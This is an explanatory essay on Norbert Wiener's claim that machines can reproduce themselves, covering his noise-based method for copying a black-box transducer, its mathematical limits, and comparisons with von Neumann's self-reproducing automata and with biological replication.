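# Norbert Wiener on whether machines can reproduce themselves

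## The question Wiener asked and the terms he set

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 until his death. Outside mathematics, he is best known for cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he argued that machines can make other machines in their own image. He described doing this by feeding random electrical noise into a machine whose internal workings are unknown, then using its responses to adjust a second machine until the two behave alike.

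Wiener came to cybernetics through pure mathematics and wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. He took a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in 1913, and in the early 1920s he developed a mathematical theory of Brownian motion (the irregular jiggling of small particles in a fluid). Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, considered this his most original work. During the Second World War he worked on how to aim a gun at the place where an airplane would be when the shell arrived, using only the airplane's track so far. Segal traced cybernetics in part to this kind of problem, in which the engineer studies how a mechanism turns an input into an output and ignores what goes on inside it. Wiener set out the wider program in 1948 in *Cybernetics*. The name comes from the Greek for steersman, as The New York Review of Books explained in an essay on his life.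 Segal judged that cybernetics contributed mainly through its breadth and its use as a guide to experiment, more than through any difficult technical result.

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. He rewrote the material completely and dated the preface August 30, 1963. The MIT Press published the book in 1964, the year he died, and in 1965 it won the National Book Award for Science, Philosophy and Religion. The title's Golem is the clay figure that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in legend. Wiener called the machine its modern counterpart.

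### Three subjects and their link to religion

Wiener chose three subjects in cybernetics that he thought bore on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machines and people. He avoided theological absolutes such as omnipotence, which leads to puzzles like whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. He took the word as a loose way of asserting very great power. The rest of the book depends on that reading, because an engineer may have something in common with a limited creator but not with an infinite one. Wiener admitted that he was forcing religious situations into a cybernetic frame, and defended this by noting that anatomists also do violence to what they study.

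Wiener found it hard to see how a being that cannot learn could be concerned with religion. He also saw an old religious theme in machines that learn to play games against their makers. In the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, the Devil, one of God's creatures, plays against God for human souls. Wiener argued that this conflict is real only if God is not omnipotent, and that in that case the creator may well lose. He gave the small example of a checkers program by A. L. Samuel of IBM, which for a time beat Samuel rather consistently. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT colleague, gave the eulogy at the award ceremony. According to WNYC's *Roethke and Bellow Headline 1965 National Book Awards* (2017), he drew nearly the opposite moral from Wiener's book, that man is safe from the machine because God is safe from man.

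Wiener linked the coordination of people and machines to religion through ethics. Somebody has to decide what purposes a machine should serve, and he considered weighing human purposes part of the normative side of religion. He also connected this subject with the old legends about magic.

Reproduction had the most direct link to religion. According to the Bible, God made man in His own image, and Wiener pointed out that a living being that reproduces can also be said to make another in its own image. He thought people find it natural to assume that "machines cannot make other machines in their own image" because they wish to glorify God above man and man above matter.

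Two distinctions depend on that assumption: one between the living and the nonliving, and one between creator and creature. Under the first, living things such as mice reproduce, while machines such as steam engines do not. Human beings already blur the second, since they are creatures who also create, but they can at least regard machines as products that cannot create. A machine that made machines would upset both distinctions. Wiener knew that the suggestion gave offense, and compared it to the offense that Darwin had given. He also limited his claim, writing that readers should not take his machines too seriously as a model of biological generation, and still less as a complete model of divine creation, though he thought they threw some light on both.

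Wiener (1961) gave the technical version of the argument in a chapter he added to the second edition of *Cybernetics*. There he started from biology and did not discuss God. People consider the powers to learn and to reproduce characteristic of living systems, and he held that the two are closely related. An animal that learns adjusts to its environment within its own lifetime, while a species adjusts over generations through natural selection, provided that offspring differ a little from their parents and pass on the differences. Wiener called this second process a learning of the race.

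### The three questions

In the 1964 book, Wiener first asked, "What is the image of a machine?" He then asked whether the image carried by one machine can make a second machine of a general kind, "not yet committed to a particular specific identity," reproduce the first, either exactly or with some variation. Finally, he asked whether the new machine can itself serve as an original, even in the ways it differs from the first. He promised to answer yes.

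Wiener drew the question about the uncommitted machine from biology. Just before asking it, he had described how a gene, in a medium of nucleic acids and amino acids, causes the medium to form more molecules of the same gene or of slightly different ones. The uncommitted machine corresponds to the medium, so it must exist before the copying starts. The original machine gives it a form rather than assembling it from raw material.

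The question of whether a copy can serve as an original comes from Darwin. If copying stopped after one generation, or if every copy of a copy reverted to the first pattern, variations would not be passed on and nothing like evolution could begin. Wiener answered that a finished copy can itself be copied, and that inaccuracies in the process supply the variation.

### Image, machine and message

Wiener first distinguished two kinds of image in order to explain what the image of a machine is. His opening example is Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth, who carved the statue of Galatea in the image of his ideal beloved. The statue was a pictorial image because it looked like a woman but did nothing that a woman does. When the gods brought it to life, it became an operative image, one that does what its original does.

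A reproducing lathe, which cuts wood to the shape of a model, can make a copy of a gunstock that works as a gunstock. Wiener remarked that copying the shape is enough here only because a gunstock's purpose is very simple. An electric circuit can have a much more complicated function, but a press that prints with metallic inks can produce an image of a circuit that itself works as the circuit. Such printed circuits were already common in electrical engineering when he wrote.

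In all these examples the working copy also looks like its original. Wiener's argument depends on the case where it does not, because he held that an operative image need not have a pictorial likeness to its original and that the ability to replace the original in its action is "a much deeper similarity." A later chapter of the book contains a better illustration, although he did not label it as one. He observed that a ship's propeller is an artificial pair of flukes, the tail fins with which a dolphin drives itself through the water. The propeller does the same job as the flukes but does not look like them.

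Doing the same job is still a vague notion, and Wiener sharpened it by defining a machine as a device that converts incoming messages into outgoing ones, rather than using the common idea of a machine as a source of power, such as an engine. Engineers call such a device a transducer. For the purposes of the book, a message is a sequence of quantities over time that carries a signal. The quantities may be voltages, currents or something else, and they may come continuously or at separate moments. The wartime gun predictor, for example, is a transducer that converts the track of an airplane into an estimate of its future position.

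What comes out at any moment may depend on everything that has gone in up to that moment, and on nothing later. For a machine with one input and one output this can be written

y(t) = F[x(s) for all s ≤ t],

where x is the incoming message, y the outgoing one, and F the rule by which the machine turns the past of x into the present value of y. In the 1961 chapter Wiener added a further condition. If the same input arrives an hour later, the same output must follow an hour later, so F may not change with the clock. A device that drifts as its parts age does not strictly qualify.

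These definitions answer the first question. An operative image of a machine with rule F is anything that realizes the same rule, so that both give the same output message for any input message. The material and the arrangement of the parts do not matter. Wiener wanted this result. He wrote in 1961 that a machine that propagates itself has to do more than produce a physical duplicate, because the new machine must be "capable of the same functions."

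The definition covers only signals, so it leaves out most of what people want from a printing press or a loom, which is to turn material into goods. Wiener conceded in 1961 that transducers do not include all machines, but insisted that the class is very general. His choice makes the problem much easier, because reproducing a transducer only requires getting its rule into another device, while reproducing a loom requires building one.

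### Sending a person by telegraph

Wiener had held for years that a thing's identity lies in its pattern. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular account of cybernetics, Wiener (1950) applied this idea to living bodies. Food and air become flesh, and the elements of the flesh leave the body every day, yet the person persists. Experiments with tagged elements had shown that this turnover is faster than people had thought and reaches every part of the body. "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves," he wrote, and he compared the individuality of a body to that of a flame rather than a stone.

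Wiener concluded from this that traveling by telegraph is not absurd in itself, however far off it may be. Radio already transmits patterns of sound, and television transmits patterns of light. If a person is a pattern, then a good enough apparatus could transmit the pattern of a human body, including the brain with its memories, and a receiver could embody it again in other matter and let its processes continue.

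Wiener acknowledged that the scheme would be difficult. He estimated that the hereditary information in a single germ cell amounts to at least a full set of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a grown person has learned a great deal besides. Scanning the body would be harder still, because a probe would have to pass through every part of it and would tend to destroy tissue on the way. To keep the rest stable in the meantime, the operator would have to slow the body's activity so far that in most cases the tissue would die. In 1950 Wiener considered these difficulties technical and called the idea highly plausible. By 1964 he was more guarded, writing that the obstacles far exceeded his ingenuity and that the scheme was impracticable "at present, and perhaps for the whole existence of the human race," though not for that reason inconceivable.

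As an argument about personal identity, this has a gap. The turnover of matter shows that a person can survive without keeping the same atoms, but not that whoever steps out of the receiver is the person who was sent. A receiver could presumably embody the same message twice, and two people cannot both be the one who left. Wiener came close to this problem. He saw no inconsistency in one individual forking into two who share a past and then grow apart, and he cited identical twins as a case in which bodies do so. But the gap does little to weaken his case about machines. Reproduction requires only that the pattern appear in a second body, not that the offspring be the parent, and the argument from turnover is fairly strong on that point.

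Wiener's use of the telegraph in 1964 is therefore modest. He recalled the quip that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg, and suggested that machines and messages might alternate similarly, with a machine generating a message and the message generating another machine. This remained a fancy for human beings, but he called it "a thoroughly realizable concept" for man-made machines of a lower degree of complexity, and it was the method he proposed. His method also avoids the probe that would kill the traveler, because it takes the message from the machine's outward responses without opening the machine.

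### What an existence proof claims

Wiener said his argument had the value of "what the mathematician calls an existence proof." Such a proof shows that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, but not necessarily how many there are or whether any of them is convenient. Some existence proofs do not produce an example, but Wiener gave a method. One method was enough, because he was opposing the belief that no machine can make another in its own image, and a single exception refutes it.

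Wiener said his method "certainly is not" that of biology. He held only that mechanical and biological reproduction are parallel processes with similar results, so an account of one may suggest something useful about the other. He also did not claim that his method was the only one. The physicist Dennis Gabor had developed a related technique in London, and in the 1961 chapter Wiener credited John von Neumann with showing, by a quite different route, that self-reproduction can be among a machine's functions.

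Wiener also conceded that some of the components were more expensive than he would have liked, given how many the copy requires, but he wrote that expense "is not a consideration of the same order as possibility." This is fair for an existence proof, and it separates his claim about machines from his claim about the telegraph. He listed operations for transducers and maintained that apparatus for each existed or could be built to specification, whereas for the telegraph he had no procedure and could say only that the idea contains no contradiction.

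In the 1964 book, Wiener gave only what he called a paraphrase of the proof, because he thought the mathematics was beyond the general reader. He warned anyone who disliked rough going to skip the paraphrase. He referred specialists to the 1961 chapter for the mathematical version, and that chapter cites his *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory* (1958) for the details.

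## How to copy a machine from its behaviour

In Wiener's procedure, the machine to be copied is a black box, a device with observable responses but an unknown internal structure. The copy consists of many white boxes, which are circuits of known design. Each white box has a coefficient, a number that sets how much its output contributes to the total, and an operator copies the machine by finding these coefficients. To find each one, the operator feeds the same electrical noise into the black box and the white box, multiplies their outputs, and takes the average of the product over time as the coefficient.

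### Why the test signal is noise

Engineers already knew how to characterize a linear circuit from its inputs and outputs. In a linear circuit, such as one made of pure resistors, capacitors and inductors, adding two inputs adds their outputs. A sine wave put into the circuit comes out at the same frequency, changed only in height and timing. Any signal is a sum of sine waves, so an engineer who has measured those two changes at every frequency can predict the circuit's response to any input.

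This fails once the circuit contains a rectifier or a voltage limiter. If a device squares its input, for example, a sine wave comes out as a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency, and two sine waves sent in together produce frequencies that neither produces alone. Testing one wave at a time therefore does not predict what the device will do with a mixture. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener recalled that when he arrived at MIT, engineers were trying to extend the linear concepts to cover such apparatus. He compared the result to the last stage of Ptolemaic astronomy, with its epicycles upon epicycles.

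Wiener replaced the sine wave with shot noise, the random fluctuation in a current that comes from electricity flowing as separate electrons. Its fluctuations in separate stretches of time are independent, it is equally strong at all frequencies, and instrument makers sold generators for it. He reasoned that no input carries less information than shot noise, so any pattern in the output must come chiefly from the machine. He also argued that the noise, given enough time, has some chance of matching any message to any finite accuracy. He concluded that if we know how a machine responds to shot noise, "we know ipso facto how it will respond to any input."

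### What the white boxes do

A machine's output may depend on the whole past of its input, so each white box starts by condensing that past into a few numbers, the Laguerre coefficients. These are not the coefficients that the operator is looking for. They are running weighted averages of the input:

u_k(t) = ∫₀^∞ l_k(s) x(t − s) ds.

Here x(t − s) is the input s units of time ago and l_k(s) is the weight it gets. The first two weights are l₁(s) = √2 e^(−s) and l₂(s) = √2 (2s − 1) e^(−s). All the weights approach zero as s grows, so the distant past counts for little. Later ones change sign more often and pick out finer detail. The full, infinite list determines the past of the signal, but an engineer keeps only the first few. Wiener's collaborator Y. W. Lee worked out a lattice of ordinary components that produces them. Boyd and Chua (1985) reproduce the lattice in *Fading Memory and the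 Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*.

Weighted averages are linear, so they cannot imitate a rectifier on their own. The nonlinearity comes from the Hermite polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, x, (x² − 1)/√2, (x³ − 3x)/√6. Each white box applies a Hermite polynomial to each of one or more Laguerre coefficients and multiplies the results. One box might output u₁u₂ and another u₃(u₁² − 1)/√2.

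He chose these boxes because they are closed, normal and orthogonal. Closed (mathematicians now usually say "complete") means that some combination of the boxes comes as close as one likes to the machine being copied. Normal means that each box has a mean-square output of 1 under the standard noise. Orthogonal means that when two different boxes receive the same noise, the product of their outputs averages to zero.

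Orthogonality is what makes the measurement work. Write the black box's output as a sum over white boxes,

B = c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + c₃W₃ + …,

where the W's are the outputs of the white boxes and the c's their unknown coefficients. Multiply both sides by W₂ and average over the noise. Every term on the right vanishes except c₂ times the average of W₂², and that average is 1. What remains is

c₂ = average of B × W₂.

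The same holds for every other box, so an operator can measure one coefficient without knowing the rest, and adding boxes later does not change the coefficients already found. Wiener also pointed out that if the operator stops after any finite number of boxes, the partial sum has the smallest mean-square error possible with those boxes.

### From averages to a working copy

Strictly, the average in that formula is over all the noise signals that could occur, and nobody can try them all. One generator and one long run are enough, however, because shot noise is ergodic, which means that an average over one sufficiently long run equals the average over all possible runs, with probability 1. Wiener granted that probability 1 is not quite certainty but called it "in practice equivalent to a certainty."

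The averaging is easy, because the voltage across a capacitor is proportional to the charge accumulated in it. Multiplying two voltages was the hard part in 1961. A good multiplier has to handle both large and small signals and act almost instantly, or it will be inaccurate at high frequencies. One of Dennis Gabor's students at Imperial College in London had invented an inexpensive multiplier that used a piezoelectric crystal and two magnetic coils. Gabor said it worked at up to about 1,000 cycles per second, but Wiener was still waiting for figures on its accuracy and the range of amplitudes it could handle.

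An operator could now read each average off a meter and turn a knob to match. Wiener saw that this seemed to require a human to do the copying, so he had the apparatus set its own knobs. The averaged voltage adjusts a potentiometer, a variable resistor that passes on an adjustable fraction of a white box's output. With suitable feedback, all the white boxes can adjust themselves at the same time. Connecting their outputs in series adds the voltages, and the sum is the copy. As Wiener described it, the assembly forms itself into an equivalent of the black box "without any intervention on our part," although somebody has to build and connect it first.

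Gabor also added up the outputs of known nonlinear devices and chose their coefficients to minimize the mean-square error. But he took his statistics from the signals that had actually reached the apparatus, while Wiener used a standard noise. A copy made in Gabor's way should do best on the kind of signal the machine usually receives and may do badly on others. Wiener also cited a 1959 paper by Amar Bose, an electrical engineer at MIT, but didn't describe its method. He said only that all these techniques involve a process of "working in, or learning," in which the operator chooses inputs for the black and white boxes and compares them.

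### A worked example

The arithmetic is easy to follow for a machine without memory, whose output depends only on the present value of the input. Suppose that the black box computes

y = 2x + 3x²,

which the operator does not know, and that x is standard Gaussian noise (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The white boxes are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. For this noise x and x³ average to 0, x² averages to 1 and x⁴ averages to 3, so the three measurements give

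- average of y × 1 = 3
- average of y × x = 2
- average of y × (x² − 1)/√2 = 3(3 − 1)/√2 = 3√2.

Adding up the white boxes with these coefficients gives

3 + 2x + 3√2 × (x² − 1)/√2 = 3 + 2x + 3x² − 3 = 2x + 3x².

The copy behaves exactly like the original but works differently inside. It has a constant-voltage source whose contribution the squaring box cancels, and the original may have no such source.

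If the engineer leaves out the squaring box, the copy computes 3 + 2x. Because the boxes are normal and orthogonal, the mean-square output of the original is the sum of the squared coefficients, 9 + 4 + 18 = 31. The copy misses 18/31 of that, or about 58%. Yet the two machines agree at x = 1, where both put out 5, and again at x = −1, so someone who tested only those values would not notice the error. At x = 2 the copy gives 7 and the original 16. A few spot checks can therefore make a copy look accurate when the noise test would immediately show that it is poor.

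Real measurements also have sampling error. With 10,000 independent samples, the measured coefficient of x has a standard error of about 0.12, so a typical run might give 1.9 or 2.1 instead of 2. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so one more decimal place requires a hundred times as many samples.

The noise must also be Gaussian, because the Hermite boxes are generally not orthogonal for other kinds of noise. Suppose the generator produced exponential noise, shifted to mean 0 and with variance 1. This noise is skewed, with x³ averaging 2 and x⁴ averaging 9. The same measurements on the same black box then give 3, 8 and 14√2, and the copy computes 14x² + 8x − 11. At x = 1, the copy outputs 11, while the original outputs 5. More samples would not correct the error, because these measurements are already the true averages.

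Zabolotnii (2026), in *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input*, calculated the size of this error for boxes up to the second degree. If the operator also rescales each box by its measured strength, the error disappears for every such machine exactly when the third moment of the noise is zero, as it is for any symmetric noise. In a simulation with exponential noise, the Gaussian boxes had 32 times the mean-square error of boxes designed for that noise. Shot noise can in principle cause the same problem, because the count of electrons in a short interval is skewed when there are few and approaches a bell curve only when there are many.

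Zabolotnii also fitted all the coefficients jointly by ordinary least squares. The error fell by a further factor of about 180, and it no longer mattered which version of the boxes the fit used. Least squares means solving many equations at once, which is easy on a modern computer but would have been awkward with potentiometers and capacitors. Wiener's orthogonal boxes make it possible to find each coefficient separately, without solving those equations, but the estimate is noisier.

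### The number of boxes

The more memory the method has to capture, the more white boxes it needs. If the engineer keeps d Laguerre coefficients and allows products up to degree s, the number of boxes is the binomial coefficient (d + s)!/(d! s!). At degree 5, ten coefficients need 3,003 boxes and twenty need 53,130. Some quite ordinary machines take a great many terms to imitate. Boyd and Chua gave the example of a meter that reads the root-mean-square level of a signal. It needs so many terms because it squares the signal near its input, whereas Wiener's scheme puts all the nonlinearity at the output.

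People have nevertheless used the method widely, though mostly to analyze systems rather than to copy them. Marmarelis and Naka applied it to nerve cells in the catfish retina in the early 1970s. *Volterra representation and Wiener-like identification of nonlinear systems* (Palm and Pöpel, 1985) recounts that the analysis of living systems with random stimuli then boomed. Researchers usually work with a Volterra series, which writes the output as a polynomial in past values of the input. Wiener's boxes rearrange such a series into orthogonal pieces.

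They rarely get past the first few terms of the series. *A concise mathematical description of signal transformations* (2026), a study of nerve cells in the hippocampus, stopped at the second degree and at 60 milliseconds of memory. *Spike Generation in Electroreceptor Afferents Introduces Additional Spectral Response Components* (2026) reports that even the second-degree estimates began to settle only after 43 minutes of stimulation. These estimates often needed about 71 hours, far longer than such an experiment can last.

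Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, later showed how to fit the whole series without computing its terms one by one, so the work does not grow with the degree. Worden, Rogers and Preston (2025), in *Machine-learning perspectives on Volterra system identification*, credit machine learning with further advances on this problem, which had often proved difficult. Engineers can use the results, for example, to distinguish a structure's normal nonlinearity from damage, according to *MIMO Volterra kernel recovery in the frequency domain using neural networks* (2026).

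### Machines that never forget

The method can't copy some other machines, however many boxes the engineer uses. A latch, for example, outputs 0 until its input first exceeds some threshold, and 1 from then on. Under noise, a large enough pulse eventually trips it, so over a long run the constant box gets the coefficient 1 and every other box gets 0. The resulting copy outputs 1 from the moment someone switches it on, so it can't show whether the input has exceeded the threshold, which was the latch's purpose.

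Such a machine lacks fading memory. The idea goes back to Volterra's own work, and Boyd and Chua gave it an exact definition. Roughly, a machine has fading memory if two inputs that are close in the recent past produce close outputs now, even if they differed greatly long ago. Their example of a machine without it is a device that outputs the highest value its input has ever reached. A single pulse of height 1 raises its output from 0 to 1, where it stays. The output of a finite Volterra series returns to its resting value once the pulse is far enough in the past, so the series must be wrong by at least a half, either before the pulse or long after it.

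Wiener knew that he needed an assumption of this kind. Boyd and Chua quote his earlier technical work, in which he considered only networks whose output is "asymptotically independent of the remote past input." For machines that satisfy the assumption, they proved a stronger guarantee than his small average error under noise. Some finite combination of Laguerre filters and polynomials will stay within any chosen error of the machine at all times, for every input whose height and steepness stay under fixed limits. But the proof gives no method for finding the combination, and in 1985 they knew of no general procedure that would find it from input and output measurements alone. Boyd and Chua (1985) added in a conference paper, *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, that the class of such machines is very wide but excludes circuits with "truly nonlinear behavior."

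In his 1964 book, Wiener wrote that his boxes could approximate "any machine whatever," though in 1961 he had conceded that his class "does not embrace all machines." Much of the difference is vocabulary, because in the 1964 book he counts only transducers as machines. He also required a black box to be stable, which rules out circuits that break into oscillation on their own. But the latch is a transducer under both definitions and does not oscillate, so the 1964 wording is too strong. So is his later statement in the 1961 chapter that the white box can take on the characteristics of "any non-linear transducer whatever." The method covers transducers with fading memory, which is still a very large class.

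### What noise may never reveal

Testing with noise can miss part of a machine's behaviour even when the machine forgets quickly. Suppose a lock reads the last 64 binary digits of its input and outputs 1 if they match a secret code and 0 otherwise. It has no long memory, so the latch's difficulty does not arise. But there are 2⁶⁴ possible codes, about 18 billion billion, so at a million random trials a second the right one would turn up on average once in about 585,000 years. Until it does, the lock is indistinguishable from a box that always outputs 0.

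The coefficients are no more useful for copying the lock than its raw output. For random digits coded as +1 and −1, the natural white boxes are the products of different selections of digits. There are 2⁶⁴ of these as well, and the lock's coefficient on each is either 1/2⁶⁴ or −1/2⁶⁴. No instrument could distinguish such numbers from zero. A copy that never opens is almost perfect by the mean-square criterion, since it errs on only one input in 2⁶⁴, but that is the only input that matters to the lock's owner.

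Wiener's statement that the response to noise reveals the response to any input is thus true only of the complete statistics of the response, which would take endless time to collect. Other test inputs have the same problem, because someone could always build a second box that agrees with the first on every input tested and differs on one that was left out. To rule out that second box, the tester must know something about what is inside the first, such as a limit on how complicated it can be, which a black box by definition does not reveal.

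## How to judge whether the copy counts as self-reproduction

Wiener's procedure produces a second machine that behaves like the first. Whether this counts as self-reproduction depends partly on how much of the work the first machine did. John von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer, had worked on a more demanding version of the problem in lectures in 1948 and 1949. The 1949 lectures appear in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death. Von Neumann designed a machine that builds a complete second machine, including the equipment that does the building.

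### Von Neumann's builder, copier and controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. In Burks's reconstruction of the 1948 lectures, the parts come in eight kinds: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, a tool for welding parts together and a tool for cutting them apart. The machine catches parts as they drift against it, identifies them and puts them together. It works from a description, a coded list of building steps in the form of a long chain of girders. A side piece at a joint of the chain stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0.

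Such a machine might seem unable to make itself. A machine tool is normally more complicated than anything it makes, because it needs complete instructions for the product as well as the means to carry them out. A machine that makes itself would seem to need instructions that include a copy of those same instructions, and so on without end. In a later version on a grid of square cells, the description of a machine took up more than twice as many cells as the machine, so it could not fit inside the machine.

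Von Neumann avoided this by keeping the description outside the machine and using it twice. The builder reads a description and makes whatever machine it specifies, using up the description as it goes. The copier duplicates a description mark by mark, without following it. The controller starts these two devices at the right moments. Call the three devices together M, and their description d(M). The controller first has the copier turn d(M) into two copies, and then has the builder use up one copy to make a second M. Finally it ties the other copy to the new machine and cuts both loose. In symbols,

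M + d(M) → M + d(M) + d(M) → M + M + d(M).

Following the description produces the new machine, and copying the description gives the new machine something to reproduce from. Because the copier treats the description as a string of marks, d(M) has to specify only M, not itself. The parent in this sequence ends up without a description, but if the copier makes three copies instead of two, both machines have one and can reproduce.

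Von Neumann did not want to count growing crystals as self-reproducing, although they also make more of themselves, so he required that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on accidental changes. The description may also cover an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. If an accident alters a mark in the part that specifies this device, the offspring and its descendants will have a changed device. If the accident alters the part that specifies the builder, copier or controller, the offspring will normally be sterile.

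### Copying from a specimen

Von Neumann also considered a machine closer to Wiener's, which works from a specimen instead of a description. It would search over an object, list the parts and their connections, and build a duplicate from the list. He called this "quite close to self-reproduction," because one could present the machine with itself. He still preferred to start from a description, because a machine that copies a specimen has to work out a description of it anyway, and a description laid out as a chain is easier to go through than a machine whose parts connect in every direction.

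In a manuscript that he began in 1952, he gave a deeper reason for copying a machine from a description. An inspector can find out the state of a working part only by stimulating it, and the stimulus may spread and change the machine during the inspection, while a description stays the same. He thought any attempt to copy a working machine without a description would very likely fail, because success would probably lead to a logical paradox.

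Richard Laing showed in 1977 that a machine can reproduce without a stored description of itself. As Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Laing's machine first builds an analyzer, which moves over the machine and identifies each part and its position. The machine turns this information into a temporary description, removes the analyzer, builds a duplicate from the description, and then removes the description. The offspring inherits any change the parent acquired during its life, whereas in von Neumann's design it inherits only changes to the description. Freitas and Merkle add that self-inspection becomes harder as machines grow, and also when a machine cannot stay still during the inspection, a problem close to von Neumann's original worry.

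Wiener used the reactions that worried von Neumann. His operator deliberately stimulates a working machine and records its reactions as data. The disturbance does no lasting harm if the machine has fading memory, because the effect of each stimulus dies away. A latch does not have fading memory, so the test would leave it tripped.

In 1961 Wiener wrote that he and von Neumann had worked on different questions. He said von Neumann had answered yes to the combinatorial question of whether a machine can have enough parts, in a complicated enough arrangement, for self-reproduction to be among its functions. Wiener took as his own subject "an actual operative procedure" for building such machines. He did not include the comparison in his 1964 book, where he mentioned von Neumann only for his theory of games.

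This division of labour is roughly fair. Von Neumann's parts existed only on paper, and his first design ignored fuel and energy. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, the grid version needed about 200,000 cells for one machine and its description, and nobody implemented even a simplified form of it for about forty years. An engineer in 1961 could buy or build all of Wiener's components. But Wiener chose an easier task, because his procedure transfers a behaviour to equipment that somebody has already built.

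### Wiener's copy under four tests

Four questions help to show how far Wiener's copy resembles an offspring: whether it does what the original does, whether it can serve as the original for another copy, whether it passes on its variations, and who supplied its parts.

If the original is a transducer with fading memory, the copy performs the same function, as accurately as the number of white boxes and the length of the run allow. The copy can also be copied if an operator connects it to the noise generator in place of the original, so that a new bank of white boxes takes on its behaviour. Wiener pointed out that this second copy resembles the first in structure as well as function, while the first copy resembled the original only in function. Errors in the coefficients pass from copy to copy, which gives Wiener's machines the heritable variation that von Neumann required, but the errors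 also cause problems over many generations.

The case for self-reproduction is weakest on the supply of parts. People build the noise generator, the multipliers and the adjustable white boxes, connect them and start the run. The white boxes end up in the copy, but the noise generator and the circuits that measure and set the coefficients do not, so the copy cannot copy anything. *From Idea to Reality* makes the same criticism, that the behaviour Wiener reproduced has no active role in its own reproduction, which is carried out by additional circuitry.

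Von Neumann's machine also depends on parts that come from elsewhere, so outside parts don't by themselves rule out self-reproduction. The judgment depends on how much those parts can already do. Von Neumann warned that someone who chooses parts that are too large and capable has "defined the whole problem away." His example was a theory that takes whole living organisms as its parts, since they already have the abilities the theory is supposed to explain. He also warned against parts as small as atoms, because the theorist would then get bogged down in physics and chemistry.

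Wiener's bank of white boxes is a very large part in this sense. Before the copying starts, it already has all the machinery to behave like any machine in its class, up to the accuracy that its size allows. The copying adds only a list of numbers, which in the worked example are the coefficients 3, 2 and 3√2.

Von Neumann had M build another M, but Wiener's scheme cannot be repaired in a similar way, by copying the whole laboratory, because his method cannot copy the equipment it depends on. The method works only on transducers with fading memory. A noise generator is not a transducer, because no input determines its output. The bank of white boxes has to keep its settings after the run, and a device that keeps its settings indefinitely does not have fading memory.

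### Genes, viruses and the prepared medium

One reply comes from Wiener's comparison with living things. A gene makes more of itself only in a medium that already contains the right materials, and a virus only out of the tissues and juices of a host. People usually still say that genes and viruses reproduce. In 1961 Wiener asked whether making a white box into the likeness of a black box is so different. He granted that the details differ, but called the processes "philosophically very similar phenomena."

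An argument that von Neumann made in an August 1955 letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg helps test this reply. He considered a fixed medium in which one can place a self-reproducing machine that also produces any object one chooses. The medium stays the same whatever the object is, so the information about the object must come from the machine. This reasoning supports Wiener on one point. An engineer can build the bank of white boxes before anyone has chosen a black box, and the same bank will copy any machine in the class, so the information about which machine the bank becomes must come from the black box.

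But similar reasoning also counts against him. The apparatus will copy a plain resistor as readily as a complicated filter, so the ability to reproduce cannot come from the black box either. *From Idea to Reality* retells an extreme example of dependence on the environment, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave in 1962. A yawn reproduces itself in a suitable environment of people.

A single gene is much like Wiener's black box, since enzymes copy it along with the rest of the chromosome and most genes contribute nothing specific to the copying. A virus borrows the host's machinery for making proteins, but its own genes direct that machinery toward making more of the virus. A cell's genes include instructions for the enzymes that copy them, so its offspring inherit the copying equipment. Von Neumann's machines also pass on their copying equipment, which Wiener's copies lack. Wiener's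 reply therefore works for the gene, less well for the virus, and not for a mouse, which is closer to what people have in mind when they say that living things reproduce and machines do not.

Engineers have since defended a similar dependence on outside machinery. Suthakorn and Chirikjian built a LEGO-based transistor circuit that drives a robotic system, which assembles a second circuit from observations of the first. In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, they compare the circuit to deer, which reproduce without reproducing the forest. The circuit has a better claim to self-reproduction than Wiener's black box, because it controls the assembly, which an arbitrary circuit could not do. The output of Wiener's black box also helps set the copy's knobs, but the knobs would respond to any output.

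### The objection from philosophers and biochemists

When Wiener presented the argument to philosophers and biochemists, they told him that machine and biological reproduction were entirely different and that any analogy was superficial. They said that machines are made of iron and brass, whose fine chemical structure doesn't affect how the parts work. Living matter, they argued, is living down to its molecules. They also said biologists already understood how it multiplies: the two complementary strands of DNA separate, and each collects the pieces it needs to form a new partner.

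Wiener agreed that the details differ, but answered that the fine structure of a machine may matter more in the newer solid-state devices, and that living systems are probably not living below the level of the molecule either. He also thought the account of DNA was incomplete, since there had to be some communication between the gene and the loose pieces in the surrounding fluid, which he supposed involved radiation. In 1961 he had tentatively suggested that the frequencies of molecular spectra might carry the identity of biological substances. Genes might then organize other molecules somewhat as one oscillator pulls another to its own frequency.

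Biology has not borne out this guess. The loose pieces reach the strand by random thermal motion, and enzymes called DNA polymerases attach the ones that fit the base opposite. Arthur Kornberg had isolated such an enzyme in 1956, years before Wiener wrote. Wiener was right that a template alone does not explain the copying, but the rest of the explanation is chemistry, not radiation. The mistake does little harm to his argument, because his existence proof did not rely on any theory of genes. It does remove one likeness he had hoped for between molecules and his machines, that both would pass on their form by a message in time.

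Von Neumann's scheme is closer to what cells do. A cell copies its DNA letter by letter, and separately reads the DNA as instructions for making proteins. *From Idea to Reality* notes that von Neumann came up with this double use before biologists worked out how DNA replicates, though his work had little influence on them.

### Copying errors and evolution

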